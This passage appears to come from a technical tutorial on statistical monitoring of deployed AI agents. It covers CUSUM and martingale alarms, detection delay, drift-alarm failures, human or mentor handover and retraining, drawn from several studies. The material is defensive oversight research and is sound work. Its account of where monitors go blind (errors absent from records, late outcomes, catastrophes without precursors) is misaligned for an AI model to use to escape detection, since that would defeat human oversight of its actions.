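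If the null hypothesis allows several distributions, the limit depends on the one that is hardest to distinguish from the new distribution. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves this in general and gives a method that reaches the limit for changes in the mean of bounded observations. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) derives a similar bound from Lorden's theorem. For example, if the robot's engineers accept any failure rate up to 0.12, detecting a rate of 0.20 takes about 267 grasps instead of 156, and the robot drops 27 extra items instead of 16.

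### From delay to harm

The table gives the formula's results for three possible changes, with A = 1,000. Extra failures are those beyond the 10% the model forecast.

| New failure rate | KL divergence per grasp | Grasps before the alarm | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0021 | 3,286 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 0.0444 | 156 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.511 | 14 | 5 |

Smaller changes cause more total harm before they are detected. If the failure rate rises from p by a small amount δ, the KL divergence is approximately δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Halving δ therefore quarters the evidence per grasp and quadruples the delay. The extra harm per grasp only halves, so the total doubles. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also finds that evidence grows with the square of the gap for changes in a mean, and shows that no single bound on the delay can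 cover every gap. By the formula, a rise to 0.103 would go undetected for about 139,000 grasps and cause about 420 extra failures.

However, the formula is meant for very long run lengths, and at 1,000 it misleads for small changes. A monitor that raises a false alarm every 1,000 grasps on average can't need 3,286 grasps to react to a higher failure rate. That figure applies to CUSUM with a *threshold* of 1,000. If CUSUM bets on a rate of 0.12, its actual run length at this threshold is about half a million grasps.

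Engineers who know the original rate exactly could lower the threshold until the run length is 1,000. By a standard approximation, CUSUM would then detect the three changes in about 350, 60 and 10 grasps, with about 7, 6 and 4 extra failures. The smallest change would no longer be much worse than the others, because frequent alarms keep the delay short. With one false alarm a year, or every 365,000 grasps, the delays grow to about 2,700, 190 and 20 grasps, and the extra failures to about 53, 19 and 8. The smallest change clearly does the most damage again.

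### Choosing a threshold

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, explains that long run lengths are practical because CUSUM's run length grows exponentially with the logarithm of its threshold, while its delay grows only in proportion to that logarithm. If the new failure rate is 0.20, making the run length ten times longer delays detection by about 52 grasps and results in about 5 more failures. If the new rate is 0.12, it delays detection by about 1,095 grasps and results in about 22 more failures.

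The best threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm and on how often real changes occur. Suppose a false alarm costs as much as five failed grasps, and the failure rate rises to 0.20 once in every 100,000 grasps on average. With a run length of A, the expected cost over 100,000 grasps, measured in failed grasps, is about

500,000/A + 2.25 × ln A.

The first term is the loss from false alarms, and the second is the extra failures before detection. Their total is lowest, at 30, when the run length A is about 222,000. It rises to 516 at a run length of 1,000, almost all of it from false alarms, but only to 33 at 2.2 million. In this example, the engineers lose far more by setting the run length too short than by setting it too long.

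If one failed grasp were as bad as ten false alarms, the best run length would fall to about 4,400.

### When the agent's actions affect the delay

An agent's choices can change how quickly evidence arrives. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) studies this in *Markov decision processes*, environments where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The environment switches from one known model to another at an unknown time. The delay in detecting the switch is about (ln A)/I, where I is the average evidence per step under the agent's policy. The policy that earns the most reward may produce little evidence.

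A store that expects low demand keeps little stock. If demand rises, the store sells out, and its sales don't measure how many more customers wanted to buy. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) simulates a store whose average daily demand rises from two items to four, and applies a version of CUSUM to the store's daily income. Detection took an average of 175 days under the policy the agent had learned for low demand, and 19 days when the agent kept the store full. Across six settings with rising demand, keeping the store full made detection about three to nine times as fast.

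But unsold stock costs money every day, so Banerjee and colleagues use two thresholds. While the detection statistic is low, the agent follows its usual policy. Once the statistic passes the lower threshold, the agent chooses the actions that best distinguish the two models. If the statistic passes the upper threshold, the agent switches to the policy for the new model.

In their own inventory simulations, the researchers compared the two-threshold strategy with keeping the usual policy until the alarm. In one setting, waiting for the alarm cost 4,980 and the two-threshold strategy cost 4,579, while knowing the exact time of the change would have reduced the cost to 4,057. Across six settings, the two-threshold strategy removed 29% to 43% of the extra cost of not knowing when the change came. These conditions were favorable because the agent had both models and the researchers tuned the thresholds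 for the lowest cost.

If the slicker packaging affected only bags, seeking evidence would not help the warehouse robot in the same way. Suppose the failure rate for bags rises from 15% to 30%. With a threshold of 1,000, a CUSUM on bags needs about 96 bag grasps to detect the change. Those grasps include about 14 extra failures, whether the robot makes them in a morning or over a month. Picking more bags makes the alarm come sooner but does not save any items. Gathering evidence reduces harm only when it causes less harm than the mistakes it prevents. Extra stock, for example, may cost less than lost sales.

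*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) measures harm as the reward an agent loses by changing its policy late. The agent controls a simulated running robot that faces broken joints, headwinds and new target speeds. It learns a separate predictive model for each situation and uses a form of CUSUM to detect when the situation has changed.

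The alarm threshold was 100 on the log scale, which nominally allows one false alarm in about 10⁴³ steps. The alarm still came within a few steps of most changes. When conditions changed every 25 steps, the trained agent earned almost as much as one that detected every change instantly. The delays were this short only because each step provided a lot of evidence. With the same threshold, the warehouse robot would make about 2,250 grasps and have about 225 extra failures before the alarm.

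The monitor never treated the headwind as a new situation. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind barely changed how the robot moved, so the agent lost little reward by ignoring it.

The nominal false-alarm rate is less trustworthy than the detection delays because it assumes that the models are known, but the agent has to learn them. The test for an unfamiliar situation also breaks the rule that a bettor must commit before seeing the result, because it centers its rival forecast on a point calculated from the outcome being scored.

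### Does monitoring stop an agent before serious harm?

A monitor can make an agent safer if its alarm comes early enough for someone to respond. The argument that it will do so rests on four premises:

- The error shows in the outcomes that the monitor records.
- It shows repeatedly before a serious loss occurs.
- At least one of the monitor's bets profits from the error.
- The outcomes reach the monitor in time.

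All four conditions hold when slicker packaging makes the robot drop cheap items. The robot's sensors show immediately whether a grasp failed, each failure causes a small loss, and a bet on more failures increases the test's wealth. The test raises an alarm after about 16 extra failures, and a safe response can prevent the rest.

An error may never show in the recorded outcomes. For example, if the robot grips the new packaging harder and cracks the contents, every grasp still counts as a success. The record then contains no evidence of the damage, however long the monitor runs.

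The monitor may fail to bet on evidence that is in the record. For example, a monitor that bets only on the overall failure rate would miss a rise in failures among fragile items if a fall among sturdy ones cancels it out.

#### Late and missing outcomes

Delayed outcomes add to the harm. Suppose the warehouse learns about damaged items only when customers complain, 14 days after the grasp. At 1,000 grasps a day and a failure rate of 0.20, the robot causes about 1,400 extra failures before the first relevant complaint arrives. The monitor then needs outcomes from another 156 grasps, which adds 16 failures. A better bet could prevent only some of those 16, because the 1,400 happen before the monitor has any relevant data.

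Detection takes proportionally longer when outcomes are missing. If inspectors check a random 5% of the grasps, the monitor needs about 3,100 grasps to collect its 156 outcomes, and the robot causes about 310 extra failures in that time. The engineers can reduce this harm by lowering the alarm threshold. At this inspection rate, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of 1,000 inspections, or 20,000 grasps, before a false alarm. A threshold of 50 restores the original guarantee of 1,000 grasps and cuts the extra failures to about 176.

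These figures assume that the inspectors choose grasps at random. If the warehouse relies on complaints instead, it can't tell whether damage has risen or customers have become more willing to complain.

### A catastrophe without warning

The argument fails most clearly when the first visible error is the serious loss itself. Suppose each of the robot's actions could drop a heavy crate on a worker. The model assigns this a probability of one in a million, but the true probability is one in a thousand.

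The best bet multiplies the wealth by 1,000 if the catastrophe happens and by about 0.999 if it does not. Before each action, CUSUM raises the wealth to 1 if it is lower, so its statistic stays at about 0.999 until a catastrophe happens. The first catastrophe, which comes after 1,000 actions on average, raises the statistic to 1,000 and sets off the alarm.

The number of extra failures before detection is a poor measure of harm here. The result is excellent by that measure, since the monitor needs only one, but that one failure may kill someone.

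A more sensitive bet would not help, because until the first catastrophe the record contains only safe actions, which favor the wrong model. A run of 1,000 safe actions has a probability of 99.9% under the forecast and 37% under the true rate. A monitor that raised an alarm after such a run would almost always raise a false alarm when the model was right.

Engineers can gather evidence safely by testing the robot in an empty area, where a dropped crate harms no one. About 3,000 trials without a dropped crate would rule out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Confirming the forecast of one in a million would take about three million. Sharing alarms across a fleet also helps, because one robot's accident can stop all the others, but it can't prevent the first accident.

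### Looking for earlier signs

A natural reply is to bet on *precursors*, less serious events that tend to come before a catastrophe. Suppose that for every crate that hits a worker, 100 slip and land harmlessly, both in the forecasts and in reality. The model then forecasts a harmless slip once every 10,000 actions, but one happens once every ten. The first slip comes after ten actions on average, multiplies the wealth by 1,000 and triggers the alarm. The catastrophe comes before that slip only about 1% of the time.

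Monitoring a precursor works only if the same fault causes both the precursor and the harm. If the robot endangers workers because its camera does not recognize their new uniforms, crates may slip no more often than before. The monitor would detect nothing unusual until someone was hurt. Engineers therefore need a reason to expect a precursor to the danger they have in mind.

Another option is to monitor signals that don't depend on outcomes, such as the model's confidence or how unusual its inputs are. These are available immediately, but they may be weak evidence of whether the agent is making mistakes.

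#### False statements by language models

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has started to *hallucinate*, or make claims that its source material does not support. The monitor reads the text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with 33 measurements for each token, including the probabilities that the language model gave to its own words. Human annotators had marked the false passages in the 2,700 test replies, but the monitor was not given these labels.

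Itkin estimates that the theoretical minimum detection delay is 1.3 tokens for an average run length of 100 tokens. The fastest detector, a neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average in the cases it caught. False passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical one would be over by the time of the alarm. This detector caught 24% of the onsets, and the best rate for any detector was 40%.

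The limit on false alarms was also loose. Replies were about 120 tokens long, so a run length of 100 allows roughly one false alarm per accurate reply on average. A monitor strict enough for everyday use would probably catch even fewer false passages.

Itkin attributes most of the delay to the network's learned score, which captured less than a quarter of the estimated evidence in the measurements. Rescaling the score does not help, because the threshold scales with it. Adding a signal based on whether repeated answers contradicted each other did not speed up detection either. The limit of 1.3 tokens is uncertain because it assumes that successive tokens are independent, which Itkin notes probably makes it too optimistic.

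#### Losing track of an object

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies a betting test to software that follows an object through a video. The null hypothesis is that the expected tracking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, never falls below a set level. The test uses the same bet used earlier to test an average loss, with low quality in place of high loss. The limit on false alarms is 10%.

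In a test of two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections, the false-alarm rate stayed under 10% throughout, and the average detection delay ranged from 21 to 178 frames. In the collection with the longest delays, the average was between 3.4 and 5.9 seconds. The objects in those videos tended to move slowly, so tracking quality declined gradually and the evidence took longer to build up.

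These results require the object's true position in every frame, which would not be available in deployment, so the researchers also tried signals from inside the tracker. In a video of a sheep, the tracker lost the animal, but its peak confidence stayed high and the test based on it never raised an alarm. Tests based on two other signals, which compared the current confidence with its recent average, eventually did. The false-alarm guarantee applies to whichever signal the test uses, so a tracker can pass while following the wrong object with high confidence.

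#### An early driving study

Monitoring inputs instead of outcomes is an older idea than most of the work on e-detectors. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried it on a simulated emergency-braking system. A car traveling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network trained only on scenes with light rain estimated the distance from camera images. In one run with heavier rain, its error reached almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

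The monitor compared each image with the training images and combined the resulting conformal p-values into a martingale. It detected the unfamiliar rain in all 92 runs that contained it and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average detection delay was about one second or less. The researchers chose the thresholds by searching for settings with short delays, so there is no proven limit on false alarms over long use.

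Each simulation also stopped at the alarm, so the results don't show whether the car could still have braked in time. At 95 km/h, the car covers about 26 metres in a second, or a quarter of the original distance.

In a second experiment, the researchers painted lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The monitor could detect that the road looked unfamiliar, but not whether the car would crash.

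## When to trust an alarm and how to respond

A limit on false alarms holds only while the data satisfy the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) examined a monitor whose alarms changed how a forecasting system learned. The monitor raised alarms in every run on real data, and the system's responses sometimes made the forecasts much worse.

### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

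The system corrected the forecasts of large pretrained models whose parameters stayed fixed. It learned the corrections with a *Kalman filter*, which revises its estimates after every observation and tracks how uncertain they are. Each score measured the filter's latest error relative to the error the filter expected, and the monitor ranked it against up to 250 recent scores. The monitor was a conformal test martingale, so its null hypothesis was that the scores were exchangeable. When its wealth reached 20, the monitor declared a drift, the filter changed its settings to adapt faster, and the wealth returned to 1.

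Han and Qu did 135 runs, combining five datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic records, with three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the system. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about 7 runs would be expected to raise an alarm under the 5% limit. All 135 raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

These alarms were not necessarily false. Weather and traffic change over time, so their scores may well not be exchangeable, and the runs were "clean" only in that nobody had corrupted the data. In a control experiment, Han and Qu gave the monitor independent random scores, and at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm in any setting, even when the runs were as long as the longest real dataset. They then ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, made of a smooth fixed pattern plus independent noise. Each of the 60 runs raised 33 to 42 alarms,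 the first within 67 steps. The test worked as intended, but the system gave it scores that were not exchangeable, as the test assumes they are.

### Possible causes

One likely cause is that the forecasts overlapped. Each covered the next 96 steps and the system issued a new one at every step, so successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. If the errors were independent noise and the score weighted them equally, successive scores would have a correlation of about 0.99. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise this monitor's wealth from 1 to about 27. Two successive p-values that low have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the scores are exchangeable, but when successive scores are nearly identical, a second low p-value usually follows the first.

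The errors may also be dependent for other reasons. A standard test for serial correlation, applied to one-step-ahead errors, rejected independence in 119 of the 135 runs. Han and Qu consider this inconclusive because the test rejects too often when the size of the errors varies over time.

A third possibility is feedback between the monitor and the filter. The filter estimates the expected size of an error, and the monitor divides by that estimate, so anything that changes the filter also changes the scores. But one version of the system, which did not respond to drift alarms and only limited the influence of extreme errors, still raised alarms in all 45 of its runs, so the drift response was not needed to produce alarms on the real data. Another version, which used a different learning method, also raised alarms in all of its runs. The study did not test the remaining causes separately,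 so we don't know how much each contributed.

Replacing the detector did not help. Han and Qu ran CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors on the recorded p-values with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. At 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas exchangeable scores would have produced an average of 1.3 to 5.2. An e-detector restarts the bets but still tests the hypothesis that the scores are exchangeable, which was false in these runs.

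### How the response did the damage

The worst damage occurred on the weather data. Even without the monitor, the filter made large errors for a short period, ending with a very large one at step 18,536. With the monitor, alarms came every 5 to 10 steps during this period. Each alarm increased the amount of change the filter assumed in its coefficients and partly reset its *covariance*, which records the uncertainty in those coefficients. The increase was meant to fade over 50 steps, but new alarms kept renewing it.

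With one forecasting model, the squared error at step 18,536 rose from about 9,800 to 115,500. With the other two, all six runs diverged at that step, meaning the error passed a preset limit and the run ended.

Han and Qu tested each part of the response separately. Resetting the covariance alone reproduced the divergence in all six runs, while assuming faster change alone caused no divergence in nine runs. A plausible explanation is that the reset increases the filter's uncertainty, which gives its latest errors more weight, so it overcorrects when those errors are temporary. Revealing the outcomes 96 steps later, as a real deployment would have to do, prevented the divergence, but the final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as without the monitor.

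The response also failed at its intended task. On artificial data with abrupt changes, the system adapted more slowly with the monitor than without it for all three seeds, and its final error was about four times as large. This may be partly due to a configuration mistake, since the drift setting made the filter forget old data more slowly than usual. The results therefore concern one badly tuned response, and a better one might have done less harm.

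Limiting the influence of isolated extreme errors did help. When Han and Qu added spikes to 5% of the traffic outcomes, the filter's error rose by 373% without the limit and by 11% with it. A fixed cut-off without any martingale kept the increase to 5% or less on every dataset, but with one model it made the error on clean weather data 9.5 times as large. Han and Qu conclude that the field lacks "a response policy with bounded cost under wrong alarms".

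### Checking the monitor before relying on it

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee for a deployed monitor also report:

- how many alarms it raises on clean data;
- how often the deployed code raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, over a run as long as the deployment;
- whether the scores depend on one another;
- what each alarm caused the system to do, step by step.

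They also advise evaluating the parts with a guarantee separately from those without one. For the warehouse robot, the engineers could simulate grasps that fail independently at a rate of 0.10 and pass them through the entire system, including its response to alarms. They would need many runs, because even if none of 60 runs raised an alarm, the true false-alarm probability could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence.

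Long deployments can also cause numerical errors. In *Retrain or not retrain*, the behavior of a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic changed abruptly shortly before observation 200,000, because the underlying wealth had become too small for the computer to store. The robot's single martingale would reach the same limit after about 20,000 sound grasps, or three weeks. Storing the logarithm of the wealth avoids the problem.

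Proofs need checking too. Prinster and colleagues found that early versions of their paper on the WATCH system omitted an assumption the theory requires. They corrected the theory and report that the experimental results still stand.

#### Hypotheses that do not require exchangeability

Some dependence is easy to remove. *Retrain or not retrain* suggests adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches, so that their order within a batch cannot cause an alarm. The test must then wait for each batch to be complete, and differences between batches can still cause an alarm.

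A different null hypothesis is often better. Kurečka and colleagues use the agent's model itself as the null hypothesis, and that model can describe outcomes that depend on earlier ones. Another option is the hypothesis that the expected loss, given the past, does not exceed a set limit. This also allows dependence, and it suits a learning agent better because the agent's forecasts are rarely exactly right. Both tests remain valid if the model changes between observations.

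Overlapping forecasts cause problems under either hypothesis. When the last outcome of a 96-step forecast arrives, the monitor has already received 95 outcomes that were unknown when the system made the forecast. A simple remedy is to test one-step-ahead forecasts, or only one 96-step forecast in every 96.

### What an alarm establishes

When a valid test with a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms raises an alarm, either the null hypothesis is false or the alarm is a false one that had at most a 5% chance of ever happening. The chance that an alarm is genuine also depends on how common real changes are. Suppose the robot's failure rate changes once every 100,000 grasps and the monitor eventually detects every change. About 78% of alarms are genuine if false alarms come once every 365,000 grasps, but only about 1% are if they come once every 1,000 grasps.

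An alarm also does not identify the fault. Ng and Ciletti point out that an alarm against their sequence predictor could mean that the source has changed, that the model could never represent it, or both. The robot's engineers would also have to consider whether a broken sensor is recording good grasps as failures. Tracking a separate wealth for each supplier, item type and gripper can help them decide where to look. But if they choose an explanation after the alarm because its wealth is the largest of many, they should confirm it on new grasps.

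An alarm does not show whether the error matters. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, the inputs change, but this group is well represented in the training data and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions could become dangerous.

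The fastest alarm may provide the least evidence of harm. In an experiment in *Retrain or not retrain*, models that had learned to predict the quality of white wines began to receive red ones. A test that used only the wines' chemical measurements raised an alarm after a median of 27 to 29 wines, depending on the procedure. The fastest test based on prediction errors took 51 to 55, but unlike the first test, it gave evidence about the predictions.

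### Deciding on the response in advance

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an anomaly alarm is useless if it comes too late for a safe intervention. For each monitored condition, it recommends specifying the assumption at stake, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) would give an agent more autonomy only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned action and a designated person to handle escalation.

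The main responses differ in what they cost when the alarm is wrong.

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Prevents further harm, if stopping is safe | Work halts until someone restarts the agent |
| Ask a human | Someone can look for the cause | Takes time and makes the next alarm less credible |
| Use a cautious policy | Work continues at lower risk | Work is slower than necessary |
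| Retrain | Repairs the model once enough new data exist | May replace a sound model with a worse one |
| Hedge the forecasts | Forecasts improve gradually, without waiting for an alarm | Forecasts become slightly worse, by a limited amount |

Stopping after an alarm is safe for a warehouse robot with an empty gripper, but not for a car on a motorway. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that cannot ask for help and could make irreparable mistakes. The agent can abstain from acting, and it learns only from inputs close enough to familiar ones that an error cannot be catastrophic. This approach requires abstaining to be safe.

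Asking a human works only if the human can judge the situation in time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns of alert fatigue and of human oversight that exists only in name. Many of Han and Qu's runs would have produced hundreds of alarms each, and an operator who received that many would soon stop investigating them.

A cautious policy must remain available while the agent decides whether to use it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, in which a fast detector flags an anomaly and a slower model then chooses a fallback. Until the slower model finishes, the controller steers so that the fallbacks stay available. AESOP reached a safe recovery area in every test scenario. A planner that did not account for the delay did so far less often.

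Operators also need to know how well the handover works, because even a monitor that never raises a false alarm can be useless if the handover fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting missed events, failed handovers, unnecessary interventions, how often a fallback was available, and how much work was lost to caution.

### Retraining

*Retrain or not retrain* proposes two retraining schedules. In the variable schedule, three conformal tests run in parallel, and retraining starts when two of them have raised an alarm. The alarm threshold sets how long a sound model is expected to run before a false alarm, but the actual time varies widely. With a target of one million observations, the middle half of simulated false alarms from a single test came between 320,000 and 1.56 million observations.

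Under the fixed schedule, engineers set the retraining date in advance and move it up only if there is strong evidence of a change. The thresholds limit the chance of a false alarm over a million observations to about 3%. This schedule suits engineers when retraining is a large project that needs planning.

Neither schedule determines which data to use. Old data may describe conditions that no longer exist, and new data are scarce. If the robot's failure rate rises to 0.20 and CUSUM raises an alarm 156 grasps later, an estimate of the new rate from those grasps has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The estimate also tends to be too high, because an unusually bad run of grasps makes the alarm come sooner. *Retrain or not retrain* suggests running an exchangeability test backwards from the newest observation and keeping only the data the test reads before it raises an alarm.

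### Hedging the forecasts

Even with retraining, the old model stays in use between the change and the alarm, and between the alarm and the arrival of a new model. *Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) uses the test martingale to improve the forecasts during both periods. If a bettor is making money against the model, the bettor's forecasts are better than the model's, so the system should move its forecasts towards the bettor's.

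For the robot, suppose half of the initial weight goes to the model's forecast of 0.10 and half to a rival forecast of 0.20. If W is the wealth of a bettor who started with 1 and bet on 0.20, the protected forecast is

(0.10 + 0.20 × W) / (1 + W).

The forecast starts at 0.15. If the model is right, W shrinks and the forecast approaches 0.10. When W reaches 20, the usual alarm threshold, the forecast is already 0.195. Because the forecast changes gradually with W, the system never has to decide at a single moment whether to trust the test.

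Protection can add only a limited amount to the forecasts' total error, however long the system runs. Forecasters often measure error by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Half of the initial weight stays with the original forecasts, so the protected forecasts give the whole record at least half the probability that the original forecasts gave it. Their total log loss is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69, higher. By comparison, a single failure adds 2.30 to the log loss of the robot's original model. In general, the limit is ln(1/π), where π is the weight reserved for the original forecasts.

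The simple formula reacts slowly to a late change because W becomes tiny while the model is right. Vovk and colleagues therefore move a small share of the money between corrections before each forecast. By a rough calculation, moving 0.1% of the bettor's money each time would give the rival forecast half the weight within 200 grasps of a change at grasp 1,000, compared with about 830 without the transfers. Their system starts from the uncorrected forecast and chooses among nine corrections, which raise or lower all the forecasts or make them more or less extreme.

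In one experiment, models learned from 10,000 sales calls by a Portuguese bank and then predicted the success of 35,211 later ones. The success rate was 3.5% in the training data and 14.0% afterwards. Protection reduced the log loss of one model by 45%. On a dataset about electricity prices, it cut wrong predictions from 9,184 to 5,846.

Both datasets had large changes in the frequency of outcomes, which these corrections fix easily. Protection helped even when the researchers shuffled the inputs so that they carried no information. When the system learned only every hundredth outcome, the gain was smaller for the bank and marginal for electricity. In a third dataset, one model gave a forecast of complete certainty every time it was wrong, and protection corrected none of these mistakes.

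Hedging improves the agent's probabilities but does not make its actions safe. A robot that now correctly forecasts a 20% chance of dropping a vase may still pick it up, unless its planner takes the new forecast into account.

### Monitoring a model that adapts without labels

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a deployed model to new inputs without using the right answers. It can prolong the model's useful life, but it can also ruin the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor that raises an alarm when the model needs to be taken offline and retrained. Like the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, the monitor checks whether the running risk has exceeded the original loss by more than a tolerance, but it allows the model to change at every step.

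Without labels, the monitor has to estimate the loss from the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model was uncertain but correct on 8% of images in labelled data from before deployment. If it is uncertain on 40% of images in deployment, its error rate is at least 40% − 8% = 32%, as long as any increase in the share of uncertain but correct images is no larger than the share of confident mistakes. The monitor allows for sampling error in these figures and updates its definition of "uncertain" each time the model changes.

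Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods. On heavily distorted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four. It raised no alarm on undistorted images, or on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another test, they made a model adapt so aggressively that it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected this too, although it relied on that model's own uncertainty.

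Uncertainty worked badly for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, and a measure of distance between the image and the known classes worked better. Checking the condition on uncertain images requires labels, which the deployment lacks. The guarantee also assumes independent observations, so it does not automatically apply to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

### Handing control to a mentor

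*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a theoretical Bayesian agent that can ask a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy, to choose its next action. The agent collects its most probable world models until their total probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It asks the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

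Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a new kind of accident. For any event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c relates w to the weight of an imaginary environment that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, the data cannot distinguish the two. As long as the imaginary environment is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids causing E or asks the mentor. The theorem fails only if the agent's belief in the true environment falls too low, and Cohen and Hutter limit the probability of this with a martingale inequality like Ville's.

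With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be 99.999%. If the agent's class does not contain the true environment, w is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The newer agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the same assumption. It believes that very large losses are possible, although its real rewards are never negative. After a long period of high rewards, it therefore expects trying something new to bring little gain and risk a large loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. It makes this prediction with its own models, so an agent with the wrong model class can be confidently mistaken and keep control.

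Both theories can use a class that contains every computable environment, which makes the assumption mild. But no computer can exactly run an agent that uses this class, so practical versions have to use smaller classes that may not contain the true environment.

#### What a test could add

A class-wide test could give such an agent a reason to ask for help that does not depend on its own beliefs. The test would use a rival model to bet against the whole class, and the mentor would take over when the wealth reached 20. If the class contained the truth, the probability of such a false alarm would be at most 5%. Cohen and Hutter's safety bound would hold even then, because the inequality behind it applies to any policy and the extra handovers only reduce the number of actions the agent chooses. A false alarm would take up the mentor's time and might reduce performance.

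If the class does not contain the truth, the theorem does not apply, even with the test. The test can end a period of misplaced confidence, but a catastrophe may come before the alarm, and the test cannot detect errors about actions the agent never takes.

Ebtekar and Cohen also give the mentor control at random times, which could help with actions the agent hasn't tried. If the mentor grasps bags while the agent avoids them, for example, the monitor can test the forecasts for bags. The probability of starting a random period of mentor control is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

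After the alarm, safety depends on the mentor, who may not understand the changed environment either. Before handing control back to the agent, the engineers need a wider model class and a reason to believe it contains the true environment.

### Restarting the test

An agent that stays in service still needs monitoring after an alarm. If the null hypothesis is true and the wealth is reset to 1 after each alarm, the probability of another alarm is at most 5% each time, so the expected number of false alarms over the whole run is at most 0.05 + 0.05² + …, or about 0.053. Repeated alarms are therefore strong evidence of a lasting problem. Each of Han and Qu's real-data runs had at least 18 alarms, which would have a probability of at most 4 in 10²⁴ if the test were valid and the null hypothesis true. If alarms continue after a response, the engineers should check the test's assumptions and the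 response before repeating it.

Restarting on a schedule, however, lets false alarms accumulate, as they do with repeated batch tests. With weekly restarts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 93%. The same problem arises if the engineers retrain every week and begin a new test for each model. The shrinking shares that work for batch tests, 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for test number k, also work here. They give thresholds of 40, 120 and 240 for the first three models, and the robot's first-order waits for a failure rate of 0.20 are 83, 108 and 123 grasps.

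A conformal test also needs a new record of scores for a new model, since scores from the old model are not comparable. *Retrain or not retrain* sets aside part of the training data for this purpose. A test of forecasts may need a waiting period while the model learns. A test of the average loss can continue through the change, because its limit applies to the robot's results whichever model is in use.
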